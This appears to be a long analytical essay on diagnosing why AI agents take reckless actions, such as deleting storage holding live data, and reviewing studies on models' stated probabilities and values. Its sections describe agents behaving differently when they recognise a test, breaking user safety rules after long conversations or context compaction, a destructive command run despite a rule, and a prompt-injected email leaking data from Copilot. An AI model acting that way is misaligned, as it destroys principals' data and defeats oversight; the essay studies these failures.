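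In their method, the experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and observes which way it tries. If the agent is competent, its choice shows which way it considers likelier to succeed. In the volume example, the experimenter could draw 100 volumes at random in a simulation and give the agent the goal of correctly predicting either that none of them holds live data or that at least one does. If each volume has a 2% chance of holding live data, the probability that at least one does is 87%. If the chance is 0.04%, the probability is 4%. The agent with the correct probability therefore predicts that at least one holds live data, and the agent whose probability is 50 times too low predicts that none does. The weight doesn't affect either choice, because nobody loses anything in the simulation.

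The main theorem limits how far the recovered probability can be from the true probability P. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible one. Suppose that P is 2% and the agent is flawless, so δ is 0. With n = 100, the error can still be 2 percentage points, as large as the probability itself. It takes about 10,000 steps to reduce the limit to 0.2 points. So an agent can be very competent without having learned the risk of a rare disaster accurately. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it does so perfectly.

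The limits may be pessimistic. In an experiment with a small artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the probabilities recovered from agents that failed completely at some goals were accurate on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also starts from the premise that agents are better at some goals than others, and constructs goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single probability. Such goals would suit an experimenter who only wants to know one probability, such as how likely the agent thinks it is that data is live.

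The theorem is about the true probabilities, and it assumes that the agent is competent in the real world, which a reckless agent may not be. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant that assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world. The same method then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. Both versions require the agent to pursue the goal that the experimenter assigned, because an agent that deliberately chose the wrong prediction could hide what it believed.

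### Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere

A principal wants to know how an agent will behave in her own systems, not only in the test. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. They make the generous assumptions that the agent maximizes expected utility, that the observer knows what the agent values, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

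Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI is then used on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. They construct two internal models that both fit all the AI's earlier experience but imply different treatments for the new patients. An observer who had watched every earlier decision couldn't tell which model the AI was using. Watching it in more environments narrows the possibilities, but if she knows only that some part of the environment will change, she can't rule out any decision.

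They also consider what an agent believes about the harm it causes, where an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Suppose that 90% of patients recover with a treatment and 60% recover without it. An AI that knows both figures may believe that the treatment harms nobody, or that the 10% of patients who don't recover with it would all have recovered without it. It might recommend the treatment in both cases, so its behavior limits its belief to a range but doesn't determine it.

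These results depend mostly on assuming that the agent is grounded and that the observer knows what it values. Those are strong assumptions in cases of recklessness. A grounded agent has the right probabilities wherever the observer watched it, so the first assumption excludes an agent that underestimated the risk there. Bellot and colleagues show that their limits widen but can remain informative if the agent's beliefs are only approximately right, or if its real goal is closely correlated with the one the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, she can infer nothing about the agent's choices elsewhere.

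### How an AI agent could mislead the experimenter

The three-stage procedure assumes that the agent believes what the experimenter tells it, keeps the same weight from one stage to the next, and behaves as it would in ordinary work. Any of these assumptions could be false for an AI agent. The next table shows three agents that would lead the experimenter to the wrong conclusion.

| The agent | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | What she would conclude |
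|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 50 times too low, and it ignores the stated figure | $40 | $40 | $40 | weight too low |
| Weight of 1 when somebody states the probability, 0.02 otherwise | $2,000 | $40 | $2,000 | probability too low |
| Weight of 0.02, but 1 in anything that looks like a test | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | nothing wrong |

An agent may have good reason to doubt a stated probability, since users exaggerate dangers and are sometimes misinformed. The experimenter can check for such doubt by varying the figure. If she states 2%, 4% and 8% in turn, an agent with a weight of 0.02 switches at $40, $80 and $160, whereas an agent that ignores her stays at $40. An agent that believes the probability is a fiftieth of whatever she states would also switch at the same amounts, so she should use the choice between predictions about 100 volumes to find out what it believes after hearing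 her figure. Better still, she could let the agent inspect a list of the volumes and count the live ones itself.

The agent in the middle row is harder to detect because stating the odds changes how much it cares. A message about a 2% chance of disaster may make an agent treat the deletion as a decision about risk rather than a chore. The experimenter could again use the choice between predictions, this time without stating the odds. If the agent's choices fit a 2% risk but it still switches at $40 in stage two, its probability estimate isn't the problem. Even then, a question about live data might draw its attention to a danger it would have overlooked while working.

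The agent in the bottom row shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be in a test. The procedure makes this more likely because it states exact odds and dollar amounts, which people rarely do when they ask an agent to free up storage. Stage one measures the weight most clearly but looks least like ordinary work. The experimenter can make it less conspicuous by putting the figures in documents the agent would read anyway, such as an inventory showing that 1 in 50 volumes holds customer data.

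An agent that recognizes a test may also behave worse in it. If it concludes that the volumes are simulated, it may delete them freely because nobody will lose anything. It would then switch at close to $0 even in stage one, and the experimenter would infer that it gives almost no weight to its principal's losses. But the agent might give those losses full weight and have correctly concluded that the test involved none.

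## The view that some reckless actions come from none of the three

The division into wrong probability, wrong stakes and wrong weight assumes that the agent compares the benefit of an action with something like w × p × L, but some reckless actions may involve no such comparison. An agent can delete a storage volume without considering what is on it, or after losing track of a warning it read an hour earlier. An observer could still work out values of p, L and w that would have led to the same choice, but the agent may not have used them. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which value was wrong, just as it makes no sense to ask what risk of a crash a driver accepted when he fell asleep.

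### Acting without weighing the risk

The agent may never have considered the risk. When it deletes a volume called "old-test-3" to free up space, the possibility that the volume holds live data may not have come up anywhere in its processing. It then behaves as if the risk were zero and would delete the volume for a benefit of one cent. If asked about live data, it might look at the files, put the risk at 2% and stop, whereas an agent that had already considered the risk and put it at 0.04% would repeat that estimate and carry on.

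An agent can also correctly weigh the action it intends to take and then take a different one by mistake. For example, it may decide to delete an empty scratch volume but put the wrong volume's identifier in the request.

Finally, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may reason differently in two runs and delete the volume in only one.

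### Warnings that fade during a long task

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent complies. After dozens of messages about other things, the user asks it to continue cleaning, and it starts deleting emails without approval. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They wrote 103 scenarios and ran each in four versions. The conversation before the final request was either short or long (about 6,000 tokens, or words and pieces of words), and the final request either repeated the safety condition or didn't.

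After a long conversation without a reminder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but violated the condition in 12.4% of runs, and the other six models did so in between 9% and 31%. GPT-5.5's rate was 1.0% in each of the other three versions.

A low weight doesn't easily explain GPT-5.5's results. The model respected the condition after a short conversation without a reminder and after a long one with a reminder, so it apparently gave the condition enough weight whenever the condition was recent. But a reminder may also show that the user still wants the condition to apply, which an agent might reasonably doubt after a hundred messages on other subjects.

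Sometimes the warning has disappeared from the agent's input. When a history gets too long, the software that runs the agent often has a language model replace the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rule forbade. The models never broke a rule while they had the full history, but broke one in 30% of runs after compaction. For 81 of the compacted histories, Chen had three language models judge by majority vote whether the summary had kept the rule. There were no violations when it had, and violations in 40% of runs when it hadn't.

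One model's summary can therefore cause another model to break the rule. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 broke it in 1 of 15 runs when working from its own summaries, and in 8 of 15 when working from a DeepSeek model's. When the summary left out the rule, the acting model could not have been disregarding it.

The PocketOS agent's case is less clear. The agent quoted its rule against destructive commands when Crane questioned it afterwards, so the text of the rule was still available to it. But the rule may have had no influence when the agent sent the request.

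### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their research came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. They ran the same models on the same tasks many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual outcomes scatter around their own average. They define incoherence (in the revised paper, "error-incoherence") as variance's share of the error:

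incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the outcomes vary but are correct on average.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 3 of 100 reruns from the same starting point. If a wrong deletion counts as 1 and a good run as 0, the correct outcome is 0 and the average outcome is 0.03. The error, which is the average squared distance from the correct outcome, is also 0.03. Squared bias accounts for 0.03² = 0.0009 of that error, and variance accounts for the remaining 0.0291. The incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0.0291 / 0.03 = 0.97. If the agent deleted the wrong files in all 100 reruns, the incoherence would be 0.

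For a single yes-or-no outcome, incoherence equals the share of runs that go well, so any rare failure counts as highly incoherent, whatever its cause. The measure is more informative when applied across many situations. An agent that fails in 3% of runs in each of 100 situations has an incoherence of 0.97. An agent that always fails in three of those situations and never in the others has the same overall error rate but an incoherence of 0.

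Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in summer 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and at least 30 attempts at each repair. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the formula based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but other versions gave similar results.

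The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions tend to require longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter runs, but about equally accurate. Software repairs showed the same pattern.

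*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. This seems a fair objection to the multiple-choice results, but it applies less obviously to software repairs, which have no fixed list of answers.

The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate a step-by-step optimization procedure, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. In a survey of 15 people, some ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to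 be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured people's opinions rather than the entities' errors.

RobertM, a LessWrong user, replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. One of the researchers answered in the comments that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the finding about longer tasks is much more robust. The research team also conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and revised their blog post.

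### What incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

But an agent can err consistently without having a wrong goal. An agent that puts the probability of harm 50 times too low may delete the volume in every run. Its incoherence would then be 0, even if it cares about its principal as much as it should. An agent whose summaries always omit a rule may break the rule just as consistently. RobertM draws a related distinction between bias from a lack of ability and bias in what a model is inclined to do.

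The term "incoherence" also covers failures that need different remedies. One agent has the right values and read the warning early on, but after thousands of words of other work, the warning no longer affects its actions. Another could have discovered the danger by asking one question but didn't ask. A third took all the relevant information into account and still made the wrong choice. An experimenter could try to separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the risky action, and then by prompting the agent to gather more information. Failures that persist after both steps are the best candidates for wrong values, though slips and some bad estimates would persist too.

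Shen and colleagues' experiment comes close to the first of these steps, and repeating the condition prevented most of GPT-5.5's violations. Losing track of a warning can't fully explain the effect of longer reasoning, however, because a multiple-choice science question contains no safety warning.

### What fixed values can explain about three bad runs

If an agent's p, L and w are the same in every rerun, the decision rule gives the same choice every time. They therefore can't explain why the agent deleted the wrong files in three particular runs and not in the other 97. They may still explain why it did so in three runs rather than none or fifty.

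Suppose that deleting the files would bring a benefit of $50 at a true expected loss of $2,000, and that the agent's product w × p × L varies between runs. If the product is usually around $2,000, it must typically be off by a factor of about 7 to fall below $50 in 3% of runs. If it is usually around $100, a factor of about 1.4 is enough. (These figures assume that the logarithm of the product is normally distributed.) Another agent might always judge the risk correctly but name the wrong files in 3% of its requests. The table shows how often each agent would delete the wrong files for benefits of different sizes.

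| Agent | Benefit $10 | Benefit $50 | Benefit $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product typically $2,000, very unstable | 0.3% | 3% | 6% |
| Product typically $100, fairly stable | almost never | 3% | 50% |
| Slips in 3% of requests | 3% | 3% | 3% |

At a benefit of $50, all three agents have an incoherence of 0.97, but random variation doesn't excuse the agent in the middle row. Its average tendency is far too risky, and although it usually declines, it does so only because the benefit is small. For $200, still a tenth of the expected loss, it would delete the files in about 97% of runs. An observer would still have to find out whether its product is low because of p, L or w.

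Developers can rerun a recorded session from just before the harmful action, as Anthropic has done with some destructive sessions, but they may need many reruns. Three failures in 100 reruns are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 6% would take several hundred reruns at each level of benefit.

A low failure rate can also be dangerous when an agent has many opportunities to fail. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation is at least ε each time, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 3%, the chance of at least one violation in 100 opportunities is at least 95%.

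Averaging several attempts reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. But they note that an agent often can't undo an action and try again. A developer could instead compare proposals before the agent acts. If two independent runs have to propose the same deletion, a 3% error rate falls to 0.09% or less. This wouldn't stop an agent that proposes the wrong deletion every time.

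### Where an investigator would place the error

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework that allows for actions taken without any weighing. They attribute incidents to how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and "cognitive errors" in what it did. They sort these errors by four functions that an agent must perform in sequence, and stress that the categories don't imply a human-like mind. The examples and the last column of the table apply their categories to the storage volume.

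| Function | Example of an error | Value that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | overlooks a note that the volume holds customer data | often none, because the agent never considers the risk |
| Understanding | reads the note but assumes that a backup exists | p or L |
| Decision-making | puts finishing the task above the principal's data | w |
| Action execution | names the wrong volume in the request | none |

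The correspondence is loose. Ezell and colleagues also count misreading a user's intentions as an error of decision-making, so that category includes both an agent that misjudged how much its principal would mind (a wrong L) and one that didn't care (a wrong w). Lapses are split between categories, with inadequate memory under observation and forgetting a goal under decision-making.

Classifying an incident requires evidence that outsiders rarely have. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues write that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a trusted user's request, or may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend that developers keep complete activity logs, including the model's written reasoning, though they caution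 that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

### When inattention looks like indifference

People tend to forget what they don't care about. If a man regularly forgets to visit his mother but never misses a football match, his memory may not be the problem. Likewise, an agent that keeps losing track of its principal's losses, but never of its task, may be inattentive because it gives those losses little weight.

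Some evidence suggests that agents' lapses are selective in this way. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents become less likely to follow prohibitions in long contexts but continue to follow instructions to do something. Chen found that summaries recorded the state of the task but often left out standing rules. In Shen and colleagues' long conversations, GPT-5.5 finished the task about 89% of the time without a reminder and 90% with one, so its lapses were almost entirely failures to follow the safety condition.

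That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the final request always restated the task, so the agent had to remember only the condition from earlier in the conversation. A better test would put an ordinary requirement, such as a file format, in the same early message as the condition and compare how often the agent forgets each. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that long contexts can also hurt performance on harmless tasks, with drops of more than 50% at 100,000 tokens. This suggests a general loss of ability rather than a specific neglect of safety.

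A reminder can help distinguish a lapse from indifference, since it wouldn't stop an agent that gives very little weight to the losses. Reminders can also be short. When Chen restored the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. But reminders only work for hazards that somebody has thought to write down. An agent that considers only the losses people point out could, when working alone, be as reckless as one that didn't care.

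## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state and the values they are given

An experimenter can most easily find out how likely a language model thinks some harm is by asking it. If the model's choices follow its answers, she can measure p directly and attribute any remaining recklessness to the stakes or the weight. If the answers have little to do with its choices, she still has to infer all three quantities from its behavior. The view that tests can separate the three and the view that some actions involve no weighing therefore both depend partly on whether models act on what they state. Seven studies published between December 2025 and October 2026 bear on this question. Nearly all of them use single choices with the relevant facts laid out in the prompt, which makes the results easier to interpret but less informative about an agent that has been working on somebody's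 servers for hours.

### Paid work that a model may fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models small programming jobs. Each model played a contractor who receives nine offers in a row. It earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any job. For each offer, it stated its chance of succeeding and then accepted or declined, and it learned the result of every job it accepted. Half the jobs came from a list of tasks that all the models could solve and half from a list that none could. On average, a model that accepted only the solvable jobs would have earned 50 cents per offer, and a model that accepted every job would have broken even.

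Each model went through 512 of these sequences. The test covered a range of Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them were overconfident. Even at the ninth offer, after repeated failures, they still put their chance of success above 50% on average. Some still became more careful. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the jobs and was making a profit, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

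A model might accept too many jobs because it overestimates its chances of success or because it is risk-seeking. To tell which, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much money the model had made so far. For each group, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

At its threshold, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If t is the threshold when the model has made m dollars, and u(m) is how much utility it gets from having made m dollars, then

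t × u(m + 1) + (1 − t) × u(m − 1) = u(m)

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so one can set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 and work out the other values one at a time. In an invented example, suppose that a model with no profit so far accepts a job only if it gives itself at least a 70% chance of success. Then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar counts about 2.33 times as much for this model as earning one. A risk-neutral model would have a threshold of 50%.

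Now suppose the model gives itself an 80% chance of succeeding at a job, but it succeeds at only half the jobs it rates this way. By its own estimate, accepting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2.33) = 0.33. Declining is worth 0, so it accepts. With the correct probability, accepting would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2.33) = −0.67, and it would decline. The model accepts a bad job because it estimates a 20% chance of failure when the true chance is 50%. Its attitude to risk makes it more careful, since it would decline a job if it gave itself a 60% chance of success.

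Every model the researchers tested was averse to risk and made roughly rational decisions given its stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too optimistic. This points to errors in p rather than an appetite for risk. The experiment did not test w, because the money was the model's own pretend earnings and nobody else stood to lose anything.

There are reasons to discount even the findings about risk. The instructions told the models to decline any contract on which they weren't confident and to be more careful after a failure, so a model that obeyed would look averse to risk. If a model accepts nearly every contract, the close fit between its thresholds and decisions is weaker evidence, because a threshold of zero would fit nearly as well. The models also had to state a probability immediately before each decision, with their hidden reasoning switched off, so writing the number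 may have influenced the decision.

### Testing a stated probability without knowing the model's values

Khurram Yamin and Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with various co-authors, have written several papers that avoid this last problem by asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test whether a stated probability could be the one behind a model's decisions. The test compares cases to which the model assigns the same probability, so it needs no assumptions about how heavily the model weighs different mistakes.

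Suppose an agent says that each of 1,000 storage volumes has a 2% chance of holding live data, and it deletes 500 of them. If 2% really summarizes everything it knows about the danger, live data should be about equally common among the deleted volumes and the spared ones. If instead 2 of the deleted volumes and 18 of the spared ones held live data, the agent's choices must reflect something about the volumes that its stated probabilities left out. Giving little weight to its principal's data can't explain the difference, because that would lead the agent to delete more volumes without helping it pick out the safer ones. The test works even if the 2% figure is badly wrong, because it compares the two groups only with each other.

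A stated probability also has to affect what the model does. Yamin and colleagues check that as this probability rises, the model's choices shift consistently towards actions that make more sense if the condition is present. They prove that without assumptions about the model's values, nothing beyond these two requirements can be tested from outside. If a model meets both, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. This doesn't prove that the model holds them, and the researchers note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests.

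The test assumes that the model's values depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. Rambachan makes a similar assumption about judges. If a model gave more weight to missed illnesses in older patients, and older patients were more often ill, it could fail the test even though its stated probabilities matched its beliefs.

The researchers applied the test to four diagnostic tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children) with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each task, they used 200 patient descriptions and repeated every question five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

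In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama. The reduction varied widely across tasks, and was 22% for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability changed in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one.

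If an agent states one probability but acts on another, the stated probability is a poor measure of p, and an experimenter who relies on it can get w wrong. For example, if an agent with a weight of 1 says 2% but acts as if the chance were 0.4%, the experimenter will infer a weight of 0.2. An observer who wrongly assumes rational expectations makes a similar mistake.

### Equivalent choices in different words

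In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask a model many questions about the same case and infer the single degree of belief that best accounts for the answers, rather than treating any one answer as the model's belief. If the model behaves as though it has a stable belief, this estimate should predict its answers to questions left out of the calculation.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. They judged whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from a model's other answers ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time when used to predict a new answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were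 much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of this predictive performance. This result is more favorable to stated probabilities than the February study by Yamin and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because a stated probability can predict most of a model's choices without capturing everything that influences them.

Some of the questions presented the same choice in three different ways. In one version, the model was supposed to act if the probability of an event exceeded a stated threshold. Another version described the costs of the two possible errors, which imply the threshold

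cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

The third version offered a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't, which is worth taking when the probability of the event is above one third. The threshold is the same when missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so a model that follows its instructions should act in the same cases in all three versions.

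GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the stated thresholds. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and Alibaba's larger Qwen3 32B strayed further from them, and the probability at which these two models acted depended on the wording. Models often had a higher threshold for placing a bet than for making the equivalent decision in another form.

This matters to anyone inferring a model's values from its choices. Suppose the instructions make a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the model should act whenever the probability of a case is above 5%, but it acts only above 20%. An observer would calculate that the model treats a missed case as only 4 times as bad, and might conclude that it cares too little about the people affected. If the threshold moves to 5% when the experimenter rewords the question, the model was probably misapplying the instructions, because the weight it gives to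 people's losses shouldn't change with the phrasing. Bets are an exception because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, reluctance to gamble could be a genuine aversion to risk.

### Values inferred, values reported and values assigned

In a second 2026 paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues used the models' stated probabilities to infer what the models valued. They kept the same models and the same four diagnostic tasks. They looked for the relative losses from a false alarm, a missed case and a deferred decision that best explained each model's choices, given its stated probabilities. Since models choose partly at random, the method assumes only that they are more likely to choose actions with lower expected loss. It recovers the ratios between the losses but not their absolute size.

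The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of a model's decisions, so the models were fairly but not perfectly consistent. When the researchers asked the models directly what costs they would use, the answers matched only 24% to 58% of decisions. The low end of that range is worse than picking at random among the three actions. The models typically exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm. Asking a model for its values therefore isn't enough to learn them, even if asking for its probabilities works reasonably well.

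The researchers then assigned particular costs to the models and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction but seldom matched the assigned costs. Those for GPT-5 with high reasoning were the most likely to get close, though they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's inferred costs moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely to move too little. Llama's were the most likely to move too far, and DeepSeek-R1's were the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

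*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another group, summarizes this result as a tendency of models to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. That describes the cases in which a model stopped short of the target, but not those in which it overshot the target or moved away from it, so it seems safer to say that the models followed the assigned values imprecisely. Either way, the results point to the values the models applied, which differed from those the user had specified. For a deployed agent, this would amount to a wrong L or a wrong w, and the method doesn't distinguish the two.

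An experimenter who states the odds to isolate the weight may also change an agent's apparent values, possibly making it bolder. Yamin and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed. The predicted improvement had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement. When the researchers also allowed for a change in the penalties for deferring a decision and for making a mistake, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models behaved as if a stated probability made deferring worse relative to making a mistake, so they deferred less often.

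The change may be smaller than it looks. In some tasks, the models had almost always deferred before they saw the probabilities, so those earlier decisions are weak evidence of what they valued. The correlation is also higher partly because the researchers inferred the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. Still, supplying a probability clearly did more than correct a belief.

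### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

Even with this method, it can be hard to identify the source of an error. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had failed to direct patients with life-threatening conditions to an emergency department in more than half of the clearest cases. It might have failed to recognize the emergencies, or recognized them but used too high a threshold for sending people to hospital.

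In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that it was largely the latter. Their main analysis covers 576 versions of the original cases, 64 of them emergencies. The service had caught 48% of the emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. It reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, so the researchers asked that model and several others how likely each patient was to need emergency care. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, all the models they highlight gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

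This looks like a case of wrong values, but a wrong probability could produce the same results. Two models might both send home a patient who has a 30% chance of needing emergency care. The first correctly estimates 30% but treats a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral as equally bad, so it refers only patients above 50%. The second treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad, so it refers anyone above 9%, but it puts this patient's chance at only 6%. If we tell both models that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad, their threshold falls to about 5% and both refer her. The instruction corrects the first model's values and compensates for the second model's faulty estimate. The ranking test can't distinguish these two cases because it doesn't detect errors that are the same for every patient.

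The study contains some evidence for the second possibility. Yamin and colleagues report that most of the models stated poorly calibrated probabilities. They also inferred how each model weighed the two errors by default. Judged by their own stated probabilities, all 18 configurations gave missed emergencies more weight than unnecessary referrals. GPT-5-mini was among them, so it is not obvious that the underlying model gave too little weight to missed emergencies. The service may have behaved differently because of instructions that OpenAI hasn't published, and the researchers couldn't test the service directly because that version was no longer available. They acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, which no choice of values can explain.

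The same study tested how well more recent models adopt assigned values. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's V4 models did so when allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off barely responded. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the instructions made one error 10 or 100 times as serious as the other. Of these results, the Claude models' behaviour fits best with the idea that models drift back towards preferences of their own. If an agent responded in the same way to an instruction to treat data loss as catastrophic, it would become more careful, but not as careful as its principal had asked.

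### Dividing the cost of a bad decision

The triage researchers had to guess at ChatGPT Health's instructions, and nobody could know a patient's true probability exactly. Sun and colleagues remove both uncertainties by inventing problems in which a model can work out the correct probability from the data provided and the instructions state the penalty for each error. They then divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts. The belief loss is the expected loss from taking the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were correct, instead of the action that is best given the true probability. The optimization residual is the additional expected loss from the action the model actually took.

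The storage volume example illustrates the division. Deleting the volume gains $50 but has an expected loss of $2,000, so it is $1,950 worse than declining. The critical level of risk is again 0.05%.

| Stated probability of live data | Choice | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | deletes | $1,950 | $0 | $1,950 |
| 2% | deletes | $0 | $1,950 | $1,950 |
| 0.04% | declines | $1,950 | −$1,950 | $0 |

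In the top row, the agent acts sensibly on a false belief. In the middle row, it states the right probability but doesn't act on it. In the bottom row, it makes the right choice even though its stated probability would justify the wrong one, perhaps because it used a different probability when it decided.

Each problem showed the model a table of past examples with up to five features and asked about a new one. With no features or only one, several leading models made no errors, including GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning). With more features, these models began to make errors, mostly because their probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off had large residuals even on the simplest problems, where it often stated a reasonable probability and then chose the wrong action.

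A residual could mean that the model can't do the calculation, or that it acted on a different probability from the one it stated. To find out, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, and did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. So with reasoning, the remaining errors on these problems point to p, or to the way the model reports it. Without reasoning, some of the errors come from a failure to apply the stated costs. These failures look more like bad arithmetic than a wrong weight, since nothing suggests that the model preferred one outcome to another.

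The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B. Rewarding accurate probabilities made its stated probabilities more accurate, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly affected the probabilities, which suggests that the model learned to pick the right action without using a probability it could report. Rewarding accurate probabilities on some examples and good decisions on others improved both. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

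The second of these results is a problem for measuring p by asking the agent. Developers mostly want good decisions from their agents. If they reward only good decisions, the probabilities an agent states may no longer explain what it does, even when it has no reason to mislead anyone.

### Training a model to follow its own estimates

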